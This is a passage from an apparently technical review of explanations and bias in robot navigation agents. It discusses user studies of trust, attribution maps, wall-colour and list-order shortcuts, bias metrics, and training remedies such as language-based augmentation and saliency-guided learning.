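Sotomi and colleagues asked 30 students and staff about their robot. Of these, 67% said the explanations increased their trust in the robot, and 73% said the explanations helped them understand its decisions. The explanations were sentences with a random ending, so the result shows how little such ratings depend on whether a reason is true. The robot also made fewer sudden stops in the runs with explanations (18 instead of 21 in autonomous mode), which may have improved the ratings. The paper reports a preference score of 76.7%, but its formula gives 83.3% for 22 people in favour and 6 neutral.

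The researchers also compared the system's output with human labels on 196 images and found 82% agreement. This measures how well the output matches people's expectations, not how well it matches the robot's path.

De Heuvel and colleagues tested a visual display on 24 people in virtual reality. A simulated robot used a lidar to drive past five obstacles towards a goal. In some trials, each object had a white outline, which was thicker the more the robot's forward speed depended on that object, as measured by a plain gradient. In some trials, participants could see the lidar's rays. Every participant saw 12 scenes for each of the four combinations of outlines and rays being shown or hidden. The robot stopped after three seconds, and participants ranked the five objects by their importance to the robot.

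The score was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a ranking identical to the correct one and 0 on average for a random one. It averaged 0.52 with outlines and 0.42 without, a statistically significant difference. If there were no ties, participants correctly ordered an average of about 7.6 of the ten possible pairs of the five objects with outlines and 7.1 without.

De Heuvel and colleagues took the correct ranking from the same gradient scores that determined the outlines. The test therefore measured whether people could read the display, which they did only slightly better than people who had to guess. It did not measure whether the gradient described the robot faithfully or whether people understood the robot better.

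The display also simplifies the gradient heavily. It leaves out turning, and it shows an object that slows the robot the same way as one that speeds it up. At every moment, it rescales the scores so that the largest becomes 1. In an almost empty room, a distant box with a tiny score therefore gets the thickest outline if nothing else has a score.

Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot's behaviour. The average was 4.6 with no display, 5.5 with outlines, 5.5 with lidar rays and 5.6 with both. People felt they understood the robot as well with rays alone as with outlines alone, but the rays didn't significantly improve the rankings. Neither display significantly changed trust. No one in the study had to predict where the robot would go next.

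Young and colleagues had 12 people walk with the guide robot. Two were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each person completed two walks under each of three conditions and rated trust and the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Route in the prompt | Interval between sentences | Satisfaction with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | no | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
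| Obstacles and route | yes | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and route, more often | yes | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

The middle version had the highest satisfaction rating, but only its lead over the more talkative version was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It therefore seems likely, but is not yet established, that adding the route made people more satisfied. For trust, the middle version scored 3.81 and the more talkative version 3.49, a difference that was not significant after correction. The more talkative version also used four camera frames for each sentence instead of one, so how often it spoke may not be the only reason for its lower ratings. Some sighted participants found it overwhelming, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not.

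Satisfaction and trust were almost perfectly correlated across participants (0.95), but this doesn't show that good explanations create trust. Participants filled in both questionnaires straight after each walk, so someone who enjoyed the walk, or who gives high marks in general, would score high on both.

Both blind or visually impaired participants said the definite tone of the sentences made them trust the robot, and one said it "wasn't guessing". But a language model had generated the sentences, and some announced turns that didn't exist. A prompt that asks for at most eight words leaves little room to express doubt, so a wrong announcement sounds as certain as a right one. More encouragingly, participants also said their trust grew when the robot announced a movement and then carried it out, so they were checking its sentences against what it did.

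Only the decision-tree study by Zhang and colleagues directly measured how well people predict an agent's next actions. Its participants predicted more accurately with the explanations, and found them about as helpful for this as a human expert's. However, the agents acted in small grid worlds. The researchers also found that laypeople had trouble spotting invented facts in explanations, so a person in a real house can't be expected to notice them.

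The same test would work with the fridge robot. An experimenter could stop it just before a doorway and ask visitors, half of whom have heard its sentence, whether it will turn left or go straight on. Suppose that 60 of 100 visitors answer correctly without the sentence. If 85 of 100 do so with it, the sentence is useful. If only 50 do, while their trust rises from 3.3 to 3.8, people are relying on a sentence that makes them worse at predicting what the robot will do.

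## Bias in a searching agent and how explanations help to find it

Developers can also use explanations to look for biases before a robot is used in anyone's home. A searching agent is biased if it systematically relies on something that should not decide its action. The fridge robot that turns towards pale green walls is biased even if it finds the fridge in every training home, because people don't choose where to put a fridge by the colour of the walls.

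The word "systematically" excludes one-off mistakes, such as a wrong turn caused by a reflection. "Should not decide" is harder to apply because it requires a judgement about homes the robot hasn't seen.

### Shortcuts, priors and plain inability

The best-known kind of bias is the shortcut, such as following wall colour. A semantic prior, such as looking for fridges in kitchens, also comes from regularities in training, but it isn't a bias as long as it holds in new homes.

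An agent can also fail without any bias, because it is bad at part of its task. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, attribute each failure of a VLN agent to one of four capabilities. Their program, CanTest, has a language model write instructions for scanned houses, runs the agent, and compares its output at every step with a reference:

- For perception, the reference is the list of objects that a separate image-annotation model finds in the same view.
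- For memory, it is the record of what the agent's earlier views contained.
- For planning, it is the route of an expert program that has the whole map.
- For decisions, it is the agent's own plan, which the action should follow.

For the agent ApexNav, CanTest attributed about 72 failures to perception, 66 to memory, 60 to decisions and 53 to planning. For another agent, Mem2Ego, planning was the most common cause, with 66 failures. CanTest keeps modifying its instructions to provoke failures, so these counts don't show how common each kind would be in ordinary use. When the researchers used the references to repair the failures, between 81% and 97% of the repairs worked. This supports the attributions, but a correct route from a program with the whole map would help almost any lost agent, even if the attribution was wrong.

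CanTest can locate a failure without revealing that a bias caused it. If the fridge robot planned a route into a green bedroom, the program would probably attribute the failure to planning, and the expert's route would fix it. The result would not show that the robot had followed the wall colour. CanTest also needs an agent that reports what it sees, remembers and plans, and the GRU agent in the hallway does not report these.

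A developer can separate bias from inability by checking whether failures depend on a particular feature. If the robot fails in 30 of 100 searches whatever the colour of the kitchen walls, it is probably not good enough at searching. If it fails in 5 of 100 searches with green walls and 55 of 100 with white ones, its failures depend on the colour. But a white fridge may also be hard to see against a white wall, so the developer still has to find out whether the robot went into the white kitchen and missed the fridge, or never went in.

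Some researchers count any such difference as bias. In *RoboView-Bias*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had robot arms grasp objects in 141 colours and from many camera positions. Their bias coefficient, σ/μ, is the standard deviation of the success rate across all the colours, with everything else fixed, divided by its mean. Success rates varied considerably for all the agents they tested. They had checked that the objects were clearly visible to people, so poor visibility is unlikely to be the whole reason.

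However, dividing by the success rate makes weak agents look more biased. An arm that succeeds with 80% of red objects and 100% of blue ones gets a coefficient of 0.1/0.9, or 11%. An arm that succeeds with 10% of red objects and 30% of blue ones gets 0.1/0.2, or 50%, although the gap is 20 points in both cases. One simple agent built on GPT-4o got a coefficient of 175% when the camera position varied, but it succeeded in only 1.56% of those trials, so it showed little preference for any position.

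Outside robotics, "bias" often means unequal treatment of people. A household robot would be biased in this sense if it failed to notice 2 of 1,000 standing adults in its path but 20 of 1,000 people in wheelchairs. This can happen even if the robot doesn't rely on irrelevant information, because it may be bad at detecting wheelchairs if few appeared in its training images. A developer has to compare error rates between groups to find such a gap, because a heatmap of one decision can't show it. None of the experiments below measures unequal treatment.

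### Kitchens, tiled floors and desks

*Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers, 2024) gives three examples of how hard it can be to distinguish a prior from a shortcut.

Hoftijzer and colleagues call the link between fridges and kitchens a useful semantic prior, but it should only determine where the robot looks first. If someone keeps the fridge in the garage, a robot with a sensible prior searches the kitchen, finds nothing and moves on. A robot that gives up after the kitchen, or mistakes a white cupboard there for the fridge, has put too much weight on a link that usually holds. Hoftijzer and colleagues also mention unusual cases, such as a pillow in the kitchen, where priors are a disadvantage.

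Their example of a shortcut is looking for a fridge near a tiled floor, which an agent might learn if all the training kitchens had tiles. Tiles can still be a useful clue. Suppose that 60% of kitchens in ordinary homes are tiled and 20% of other rooms are. In a house with one kitchen and three other rooms, a room picked at random has a 25% chance of being the kitchen. If the room is tiled, the chance rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 3 × 0.2) = 50%, and if it isn't, the chance falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 3 × 0.8) = 14%. It is therefore sensible for a robot to try the tiled room first. The robot is biased if it treats tiles as proof, for instance by driving past an untiled room with an oven in it.

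The third example comes from computer-generated houses, where the software always puts small objects on larger ones, such as a pen on a desk in the bedroom. Pens are often on desks in real homes too, so the robot may use the desk to decide where to search, but it shouldn't need the desk to recognise a pen. A developer can test whether it does by putting a pen in full view of the robot on the living-room floor. If the robot ignores the pen, it is relying on the desk to recognise pens.

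So whether an agent is biased can depend on how much weight it gives a feature and in which decision. Wall colour is a simpler case because it should have almost no weight in any decision.

### Red kitchens and green bedrooms

Hoftijzer and colleagues deliberately built a wall-colour bias into an agent's training houses to see whether the agent would pick it up. They took computer-generated houses with a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room, and made them as alike as possible. Every house had exactly one of each of nine targets, always in the matching room:

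- the fridge, kettle and apple in the kitchen
- the bed, dresser and alarm clock in the bedroom
- the sofa, television and newspaper in the living room

Objects of the same type looked identical, and the researchers removed windows and wall decorations. In all 20 training houses, kitchens had red walls, bedrooms green and living rooms blue.

The agent, EmbCLIP, processes images with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP stays fixed during training, while a recurrent memory learns to choose actions from CLIP's output. The researchers tested the agent on five layouts it had never seen, so that it could not have memorised where things were, and ran 1,080 episodes for each test set. In the reference set, the walls had their usual colours. In the next set, only the target's room changed colour, to one of the two colours the agent had seen in the other rooms.

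| Version of EmbCLIP | Success, usual colours | Success, target's room repainted | Relative drop | SPL, usual colours | SPL, target's room repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known targets only | 68% | 30% | 56% | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Open to new targets | 45% | 14% | 69% | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The 69% drop in success that the paper highlights is a relative drop for the second version, which the researchers used as the baseline for their remedy. The first version lost more in percentage points (38 against 31). Chance can't plausibly explain losses this large over 1,080 episodes, though five layouts are a small sample of houses.

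A drop in performance after repainting the walls shows that the agent depends on wall colour somehow, but not what rule it has learned. It might be searching for red walls when its target is a fridge. It might also have trouble recognising a fridge in front of a green wall, or perform worse in any house that looks different from its training houses.

The researchers separated these possibilities by repainting further rooms in two ways. A change is "deceptive" if the colour that the agent associates with the target now appears in a wrong room, and "nondeceptive" if that colour is nowhere in the house. For a fridge search, the houses could look like this:

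| Test | Kitchen | Bedroom | Living room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual colours | red | green | blue |
| Target's room repainted | green | green | blue |
| Two rooms, nondeceptive | green | blue | blue |
| Two rooms, deceptive | green | red | blue |

In the last two rows, the fridge is in front of the same green wall, and two rooms have changed colour. If the agent's problem were recognition or general confusion, it should do about equally badly in both rows. If it searches for red, it should do worse in the last row, because it will go to the bedroom.

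The agent did worse with deceptive changes on success, SPL and final distance from the target. These changes even did more harm than several nondeceptive ones. The episodes were also shorter, which is the most informative result. A confused agent would probably wander, as this one did when its colour was missing from the house. With the colour in the wrong room, the agent apparently went straight there, searched and ended the episode. On one route, it was looking for a bed, went into a living room with green walls and stopped when it saw the sofa, without searching the bedroom.

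Hoftijzer and colleagues conjecture that the agent went straight to the wrong room. Their four measures don't include how often it entered that room first, which would have tested this directly. Still, more failures together with shorter searches fit a colour rule and are hard to explain otherwise.

The evidence came from repainting the walls of the houses rather than from a saliency map. A saliency map might well have highlighted the red walls, but a developer could have seen this as harmless, since walls also show the robot where it can't drive. Repainting changes the walls' colour but not their position, so it tests the effect of colour separately.

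The experiment shows that an agent can learn such a shortcut, but it does not measure how often ordinary agents do. Twenty nearly identical houses with a perfect colour code are an extreme case, and the researchers deliberately limited the training data.

### Always the second target

A bias doesn't have to come from a regularity in the training environment. Wang, Sebastián and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Decision*, trained a simulated robot to move to one of two or three targets on an empty plane. The robot had no camera. Its policy, a small neural network, received a list of numbers giving the robot's position and speed, followed by the relative position of each target. The reward made going to the nearest target the best strategy.

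The researchers wanted to check that the order of the targets in the list didn't affect the robot's choice. They ran each saved version of the policy from 200 random starting situations and recorded how often the robot went to the nearest target. They also compared the list positions of the nearest target and the target the robot chose. If the nearest target is first, second and third about equally often, the robot's choices should be spread about equally too. If the robot picks the second target in the list in 160 of 200 cases, it is using the order.

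The robot had learned to head for the second target in the list. The position a policy favoured seemed to depend only on the network's random starting weights, and further training did not correct the bias. This may be because the robot could cross the whole area in about a dozen steps, so going to the wrong target wasted little time. Slowing the robot down partly corrected the bias. Shuffling the list at every step of training worked much better, which confirms that the list's order caused the bias, though the robot still didn't always choose the nearest target.

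This bias is not a shortcut, since a target's place in the list gave no information about its distance. It would also be easy to miss in an explanation of a single decision, because it shows up only over many starting situations. An attribution method would presumably give high scores to the second target's coordinates, but those scores would look normal if the second target happened to be the nearest.

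### From an explanation to a bias

Both groups of researchers knew what to look for, because Hoftijzer and colleagues had chosen the wall colours themselves and Wang and colleagues set out to check the order of the list. The developer of an ordinary robot that searches for fridges doesn't know whether to test for bias by repainting the walls, replacing the floor or taking away the lamps. If there are 30 such features and each test takes 100 searches, testing them all takes 3,000. If an attribution map highlights the wall and the floor beside the doorway, she can test those two first, which takes 200 searches.

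To get from a map with a bright wall to the conclusion that the robot is biased, she needs four premises:

1. The map is faithful, so the turn really did depend on the wall.
2. The feature is irrelevant to finding a fridge.
3. The robot relies on it repeatedly, and not just at this doorway.
4. Changing the feature changes what the robot does.

Faithfulness depends on the method, and plain attention weights did badly in the erasure tests on VLN agents. Even a faithful map may not show which feature the agent responded to. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis on image models, discusses the possibility that attribution maps reveal too little because they show which part of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. The bright patch on the wall could reflect the wall's colour, the texture of the wallpaper or the edge of the door frame, and only the colour would be the bias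 that the developer suspects.

### Robot arms that leave out the drawer

Some policies are built so that part of the explanation has to be faithful. In *SIR*, Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026) used scene graphs to train robot arms for kitchen tasks. Their system represents each object in the camera image as a point in a graph, with a cropped picture of the object and its coordinates. A learned module scores the objects and keeps only the few with the highest scores. The part that generates the movement receives only these objects and the instruction, so a removed object can't influence the movement through its own entry in the graph.

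For each task, the researchers counted how often the policy kept each object over 100 trials. In one version, the module was free to choose which objects to keep. When the task was to close a drawer, this version succeeded 81% of the time but kept the drawer in only 11% of the cases where it was in the graph. It regularly kept the oven, the microwave and a window.

In another version, training encouraged the module to keep objects relevant to the instruction. When the task was to close a cabinet or microwave door, this version kept almost nothing but the robot's body and gripper. The free version kept the cabinet and the microwave over 70% of the time, but it scored more than five points lower.

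Mattes and colleagues conclude that the training data has a positional bias. The door is always in nearly the same place relative to the robot, so the arm can repeat a fixed movement without locating the door. They also suspect that objects such as the oven provide enough information through chance correlations. If so, the 81% success rate is misleading about what the arm can do, a problem they could not have found without the graphs.

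The conclusion is plausible but needs another test. The cropped pictures are rectangles, so a crop of the robot's arm may include part of the door behind it. If the drawer is always next to the oven, the policy may also infer the drawer's position from the oven's coordinates. It would then be locating the drawer indirectly rather than ignoring its position. Moving the door by 20 cm and nothing else would help to decide. If the arm still reaches for the old position, it is repeating a fixed movement. The paper's main results include trials with extra objects in the scene, but none in which the researchers moved the door or drawer to check this explanation.

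### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

The premise that a feature is irrelevant comes from a person's judgement, which researchers have tried to turn into a measurement. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the ISS masking method for robot arms, divide each camera image into three regions. One contains the arm and its gripper, another the objects and surfaces that the task needs, and the last everything that plays no physical part in the task, such as wall colours, reflections and unrelated objects. They call this last region "nuisance". Their Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the most influential patches that lie in it:

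$$\mathrm{NMR}_k=\frac{|H_k\cap N|}{|H_k|}$$

H_k is the set of patches with the top k% of ISS scores, and N is the nuisance region. The researchers average the ratio over many images. If the top 10% of an image's 256 patches are 26 patches, and 13 of those lie on the wall, the ratio is 0.5. A policy that responds only to the arm and the relevant objects should score close to 0.

The correlation of −0.77 with task success mentioned earlier is for this ratio at k = 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ratio predicts how well a policy generalises. But the calculation pools the 18 tasks the arm had trained on (59% success), 13 partly similar ones (29%) and 10 entirely new ones (17%), so it doesn't show how well the ratio predicts success among the new tasks alone. It also covers only one policy, whereas a developer would most want to use the ratio to choose between two.

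The ratio also isn't adjusted for the size of the nuisance region. If the region covers 60% of an image, a map with random scores has a ratio of about 0.6. Tasks with small objects would then tend to have a higher ratio, and they may also be harder, which could produce part of the correlation without any bias. The reported figures for closing a jar suggest that the camera view affects the ratio a good deal. At one moment in the task, under four kinds of disturbance, the ratio was between 0.02 and 0.15 for the camera on the arm's wrist and between 0.24 and 0.56 for the camera in front. The wrist camera is close to the gripper, so the nuisance region presumably covers less of its image. Dividing the ratio by the region's share of the image would make it easier to compare views and tasks.

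Marking regions as relevant or nuisance is a problem in navigation. A wall can be background for a robot arm on a table, but a driving robot needs walls to know where it can go. The wall's position is relevant and its colour is not, but both belong to the same patches. Marking the wall as nuisance will make a robot that sensibly avoids it look biased, while marking it as relevant will make a robot that follows green paint look sound. The ratio would work better for things that a searching robot can ignore altogether, such as pictures on the wall, though even those may be a clue to the type of room.

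A simulator can supply the exact regions, but in a real kitchen another network has to find them, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its errors carry over into the ratio.

### One doorway or a thousand

A single map can't show that the robot relies on wall colour repeatedly. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose adding up the saliency scores for each object and averaging the totals over a fixed set of inputs. Leaving out a weighting by the network's hidden units, the profile for an object o is

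$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ \sum_{p\in P_o(x)} R_p(x)$$

Here X is the set of inputs, P_o(x) is the set of pixels that show the object in input x, and R_p is the saliency score of pixel p. For the fridge robot, the developer would collect 50 views of doorways and compare the average totals for walls, floors and furniture. Because the views stay the same throughout training, any change in the profile must come from the network, so she could also see when the robot began to depend on walls.

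Large objects tend to get large saliency totals, so a high total for walls means little by itself. The researchers therefore compare profiles between conditions, for example between agents that received different rewards. The developer could train a second robot in houses with randomly coloured walls. If walls account for 40% of the saliency in the first robot and 15% in the second, their size can't explain the difference, since both robots see the same 50 views.

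If the robot follows wall colour only when it can't see any furniture, averaging over all the views may hide this, so the developer may first have to sort the views by whether they show furniture.

Beylier and colleagues applied their method to game-playing agents and simulated human bodies. They state that profiles alone can't establish that a policy uses a feature, so they combine profiles with behavioural tests, such as changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout.

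### Changing the feature

The test of whether behaviour changes is the most important of the four premises, because it can make up for a weak map. If the developer repaints the kitchens in 100 houses and the robot stops finding them, it no longer matters much whether the original map was faithful, since the map has already suggested the test. Testing in many houses also shows whether the reliance recurs. The developer still has to judge whether the feature is irrelevant, because experiments on the robot can't show where people keep their fridges.

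If a researcher paints the walls purple and the robot has never seen purple walls, it may fail because the whole image is unfamiliar, much as masked images can mislead a policy. Hoftijzer and colleagues avoided this by using only colours from training, so each colour was familiar and only its combination with the room was new.

She should also predict how the behaviour will change, because a specific prediction such as "the robot will go into the bedroom if I paint it green" fits far fewer faults than "the robot will do worse". The deceptive test was convincing for the same reason, as was the experiment in which researchers changed the cheese-seeking network's activations and it went to the place they had chosen.

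If changing only the green walls or only the tiles doesn't affect the robot's behavior, the robot may still be biased, because either feature may be enough to trigger the bias. If the map highlighted both features, the tester should change them separately and then together.

### Whether maps help people to find biases

All this assumes that a developer can look at a map and suspect the right bias. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested how far maps help people with image classifiers, which are simpler to explain than robots. Participants saw examples of a classifier's decisions, and some participants also saw attribution maps. They all then predicted the classifier's decisions on new images. The score was the accuracy of people who had seen maps divided by the accuracy of those who hadn't, so 75% with maps and 60% without would give 1.25.

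One of the classifiers distinguished huskies from wolves and had a bias built in through its training images. In this well-known example, the classifier relies on the background, typically snow behind the wolves, instead of the animal. For this classifier, participants predicted the decisions significantly better with maps from three of the methods: Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and occlusion (which hides parts of the image).

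The researchers also used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with many categories, to test whether maps help people understand why a classifier fails. None of the methods detectably improved on the results without maps, although the same maps had worked for huskies and wolves. The reported statistics imply eight groups with 241 people, or about 30 per group, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

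Fel, whose thesis includes this study, concludes that attribution maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones. The husky classifier had one bias, which was visible in the picture and easy to name. The green walls are similar, so a developer would have a fair chance of finding them with a map. However, she would have to look at maps from many steps, and a robot's wrong turn is harder to recognise as an error than a wolf labelled "husky".

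Other biases have no visible sign in the camera image. No part of the image corresponds to "second in the list", and an arm that repeats a fixed movement may not be responding to the image. Hoftijzer and colleagues also mention image classifiers that rely on textures of particular frequencies, which people can hardly notice. In such a case, a map might highlight the right wall, but the developer would see only ordinary plaster and change its colour, which would make no difference.

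## Using explanations to reduce bias

A developer who finds that her robot follows green walls can retrain it in houses whose wall colours change at random. The colour then no longer predicts the room, so the robot gains nothing from learning it. Researchers call this domain randomisation, and Hoftijzer and colleagues concede that it may well be enough for a bias as simple as the one they studied. But the developer needs a simulator in which she can repaint the walls, and many simulated homes are hard to edit because they are 3D scans of real ones. Domain randomisation is also inconvenient for biases that involve several objects, such as expecting every pen to be on a desk.

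Other remedies leave the simulated houses as they are, but they differ in how much the developer has to know about the bias beforehand.

### A bias the developer can name

Hoftijzer and colleagues propose language-based augmentation, which changes the numbers that the robot computes from an image instead of the image itself. It relies on the agent's image encoder, CLIP, which gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. If someone repainted a green wall blue, the embedding of the camera image should therefore shift in roughly the same direction as the difference between the embeddings of "blue wall" and "green wall". The formula is

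$$I_t^{LB}=I_t+\alpha\,(T_i-T_j),\qquad i\neq j$$

Here I_t is the embedding of the image at step t, T_i and T_j are the embeddings of two descriptions such as "a photo of a blue wall", and α sets the size of the shift. Three colours give six differences:

- blue − red and red − blue
- blue − green and green − blue
- red − green and green − red

At every step, the program picks one of the six shifts at random, adds it to the image embedding and passes the result to the agent's memory. The researchers found by tuning that α = 50 worked well. The method adds one layer to the network and increased training time only from 88 to 90 GPU-hours. The shifts are meant to change what the agent learns, whereas the steering vectors used on AwareVLN change a finished policy.

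The shifts are meant to simulate the same room with different wall colours, but most of them don't correspond to repainting it. In a green room, only two of the six differences subtract green, and "blue − red" subtracts red even though the walls aren't red. The six differences also cancel out in pairs, so the average shift is zero. In effect, the method adds noise to the part of the embedding that distinguishes the three colours. This can still work, because the noise makes wall colour a less reliable cue for finding the kitchen.

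For the version of the agent that accepts new targets, repainting the target's room reduced success by 23% with the augmentation and 69% without it, both in relative terms. The table also includes the version limited to known targets, which has no augmentation.

| Version of EmbCLIP | Success, usual colours | Success, target's room repainted | SPL, usual colours | SPL, target's room repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
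| Open to new targets | 45% | 14% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Open to new targets, augmented | 39% | 30% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Known targets only | 68% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.13 |

The augmentation more than doubled success in the repainted houses but lowered it by six points in houses with the usual colours. The augmented agent's relative drop is smaller partly because it started lower. If it had started at 45%, a fall to 30% would have been a relative drop of 33%.

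The agent for known targets, in the last row, follows wall colour, yet it did as well as the repaired agent in the repainted houses and much better in the others. On these figures, a developer whose robot has to find only the nine objects it trained on would have no reason to prefer the repaired agent. Hoftijzer and colleagues used the open version because it passes CLIP's embedding straight to the memory, where they can add the shifts.

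They tested the method only with the correct bias and a complete list of colours. If the developer left out red, the only shifts would be blue − green and its opposite, and the robot could probably still pick out red kitchens. If she blamed the tiles when the robot was relying on the paint colour, she would add noise to "tiled floor" and "wooden floor". The robot would keep its bias and lose a clue that can help it find kitchens. So before using this method, she should confirm that she has identified the right bias with a test such as repainting.

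The study also has no control in which the shifts come from unrelated words, such as "old car" minus "new car". Noise of this size might have helped regardless of which words it came from, so we can't tell how much the colour names mattered.

### A bias located in the image

An attribution map sometimes shows that a robot depends on the wall, but not whether it depends on the wall's colour, its texture or something else. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) proposes a training method that uses saliency maps directly, so nobody has to interpret them. The paper tests the method on simulated bodies and robot arms, not on navigation.

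Their network estimates the future reward Q(s, a) from the camera image s. During training, the program repeatedly computes a saliency map for this estimate, keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest scores (2% in two of the tasks) and blacks out the others. It then adds a penalty, called the consistency loss, if the estimate changes:

$$L_C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The mask M is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the rest. If the estimate is 0.8 for the full image and 0.3 for the masked one, the penalty is 0.25. Training reduces this penalty by making the network rely more on the highlighted pixels.

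The network also has to predict the map. The program blends a random photograph into the image, and the network must work out from this altered image which pixels the map highlighted in the original:

$$L_{SL}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(\hat M(\tau(s),a),\,M\big)\Big]$$

τ(s) is the altered image, M̂ is the predicted map, and BCE is a standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions. This should teach the network to recognise the important parts of a scene against any background. A useful by-product is that the finished agent can output an estimate of its own saliency map with each action, without the extra runs that masking methods need.

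The researchers trained agents on five tasks with a fixed background, then replaced the background with videos. In a harder test, they also replaced the ground and the shadows. The table shows average scores.

| Training method | Training background | New background | New background, ground and shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With prediction of the map | 940 | 789 | 375 |
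| With both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

In the hardest test, the combination scored about twice as much as either part alone. The best competing method averaged 468.

An unfaithful map could make the method fail, since the network would learn to rely on the wrong pixels. Bertoin and colleagues discuss this risk at the start of training, when the network's weights and maps are random. They argue that a random selection of pixels usually preserves enough information because neighbouring pixels are similar, and that the network's main objective, predicting rewards, keeps correcting its estimates. The scores suggest that training recovers from a bad start in these tasks.

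A faithful map of a biased policy would be more dangerous. If the fridge robot follows green walls, a faithful map highlights the wall, and the consistency loss trains the network to reach the same estimate from the wall alone. This would strengthen the shortcut, because nothing in the formula distinguishes a wall from a fridge. In the experiments by Bertoin and colleagues, the background stayed the same throughout training, so it couldn't help an agent choose an action, whereas in the houses of Hoftijzer and colleagues, wall colour predicted the room perfectly. The blended photographs might weaken a colour cue, but the good results against new backgrounds don't show that the method would remove this kind of shortcut.

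The developer could remove the walls from the mask herself, but the robot also needs to see walls to know where it can drive. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their method might do badly if every pixel matters.

After this training, she also couldn't use a sufficiency test, which keeps only the highlighted pixels, as independent evidence that the maps are faithful. The network would do well on the test because it has been trained to give the same estimate for those pixels as for the whole image.

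The method also failed badly in one test. A simulated robot arm that had to put a peg into a box scored 183.9 in training but −72.0 in a test with different colours and textures. The best competing method scored 16.9 in that test, and even an ordinary agent did better than the new method, with −59.6. The new method came first in two other test environments.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use saliency masks in a way that depends less on the map. Their agents learn from recorded movements without rewards and receive a task only afterwards. The image encoder learns by predicting what will happen after an action, and by working out which action led from one image to the next. It does both with the full image and again with a masked one:

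$$L=L_{\text{full}}+\beta\,L_{\text{masked}}$$

The right answers come mostly from the recordings rather than from the network's own estimate of future reward. If the mask wrongly hides the legs of a walking figure, the first term still trains the encoder on the whole image. For the walking figure, the average score was 341 with β = 0, 373 with 0.2, 439 with 0.5 and 396 with 1, so relying too much on the maps reduced the gain. Adding the saliency part also helped some bodies more than others, raising the score of a four-legged robot from 352 to 485 but that of a simulated cheetah only from 600 to 602.

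Sun and colleagues tested their agents on new tasks but not in new surroundings. Their results therefore show that the agents learned better, but not that they were less biased.

### A bias assumed from the task

A developer can look for bias by starting from common errors in object search. In *Unbiased Directed Object Attention Graph for Object Navigation*, Dang, He and colleagues (2022) suspected that agents pay too much attention to objects that are easy to see. An agent looking for a mobile phone may head for a large television nearby and ignore a blurry laptop across the room, although the phone is more likely to be near the laptop.

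They did use a simple kind of explanation, the weights that earlier agents had learned for each object. Fridges and floor lamps had high weights, while phones and alarm clocks had low ones. On average, the most favoured object got more than ten times as much attention as the least favoured.

Their remedy is a table covering 22 kinds of object. It has an entry for every pair, such as how much attention a laptop deserves when the target is a phone. The agent learns these entries by trial and error, separately from what each object looks like. It combines them with a second set of weights that depends on the current view:

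$$G_q=w_n\,G^{\text{table}}_{q,p}+w_v\,G^{\text{view}}_{q}$$

Here q is an object in view, p is the target, and w_n and w_v are learned. Suppose w_n is 0.7 and w_v is 0.3. If the laptop has a value of 0.4 in the table and 0.1 from the view, its attention is 0.31. A television with 0.1 in the table and 0.5 from the view has an attention of 0.22, so the laptop gets more attention even though the television is easier to see. The agent multiplies each object's features by that object's attention before choosing an action.

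With the additions, the agent's success rate rose from 69.1% to 74.3%, and its SPL rose from 0.379 to 0.403. The attention weights don't account for all of this gain, because the researchers also slightly changed how the network combines its inputs. Without that change, success was still 73.6%. The table mattered most, since using only the weights from the current view gave 67.4%, worse than using neither set (70.8%).

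After the repair, the average attention was similar for all objects, which Dang and colleagues take as a sign that the improvement comes from removing the bias. But their design aims to spread attention evenly, and doing so isn't always desirable. They note that a preference for visible objects can help, since someone looking for a plate would sensibly look for a cabinet before a fork. A more direct test would be to move the television closer to the agent, leave the phone and laptop where they are, and check whether the agent still heads for the laptop.

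Another approach is to treat a habit as a cause of the action, estimate its effect and subtract it. Suppose the developer gives the fridge robot a blank image, and it scores turning left at 1.5 and going forward at 0.5. With the real image, the scores are 2.0 and 1.6. Subtracting the blank-image scores leaves 0.5 and 1.1, so what the robot sees favours going forward. This would work for a habit such as usually turning left, which doesn't depend on the view. It wouldn't remove the wall-colour shortcut, because the green wall is only in the real image.

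An, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Evidence Regulation via Relational Bias for Zero-Shot Object Navigation*, use the word "bias" for something they add on purpose. Their system, SER-Nav, is a modular robot that needs no navigation training. A language model lists in advance which objects usually occur near the target and which ones look like it. For a sofa, a coffee table is a good sign and a chair is a possible source of confusion. The robot scores each frontier f, an edge of the explored area, by

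$$\mathrm{score}(f)=\frac{S(f)+A(f)}{1+I(f)+C(f)}$$

S is a VLM's estimate of how well the view matches the target, and C is the travel cost. A is support from the target or related objects nearby, and I is inhibition from objects that look like the target.

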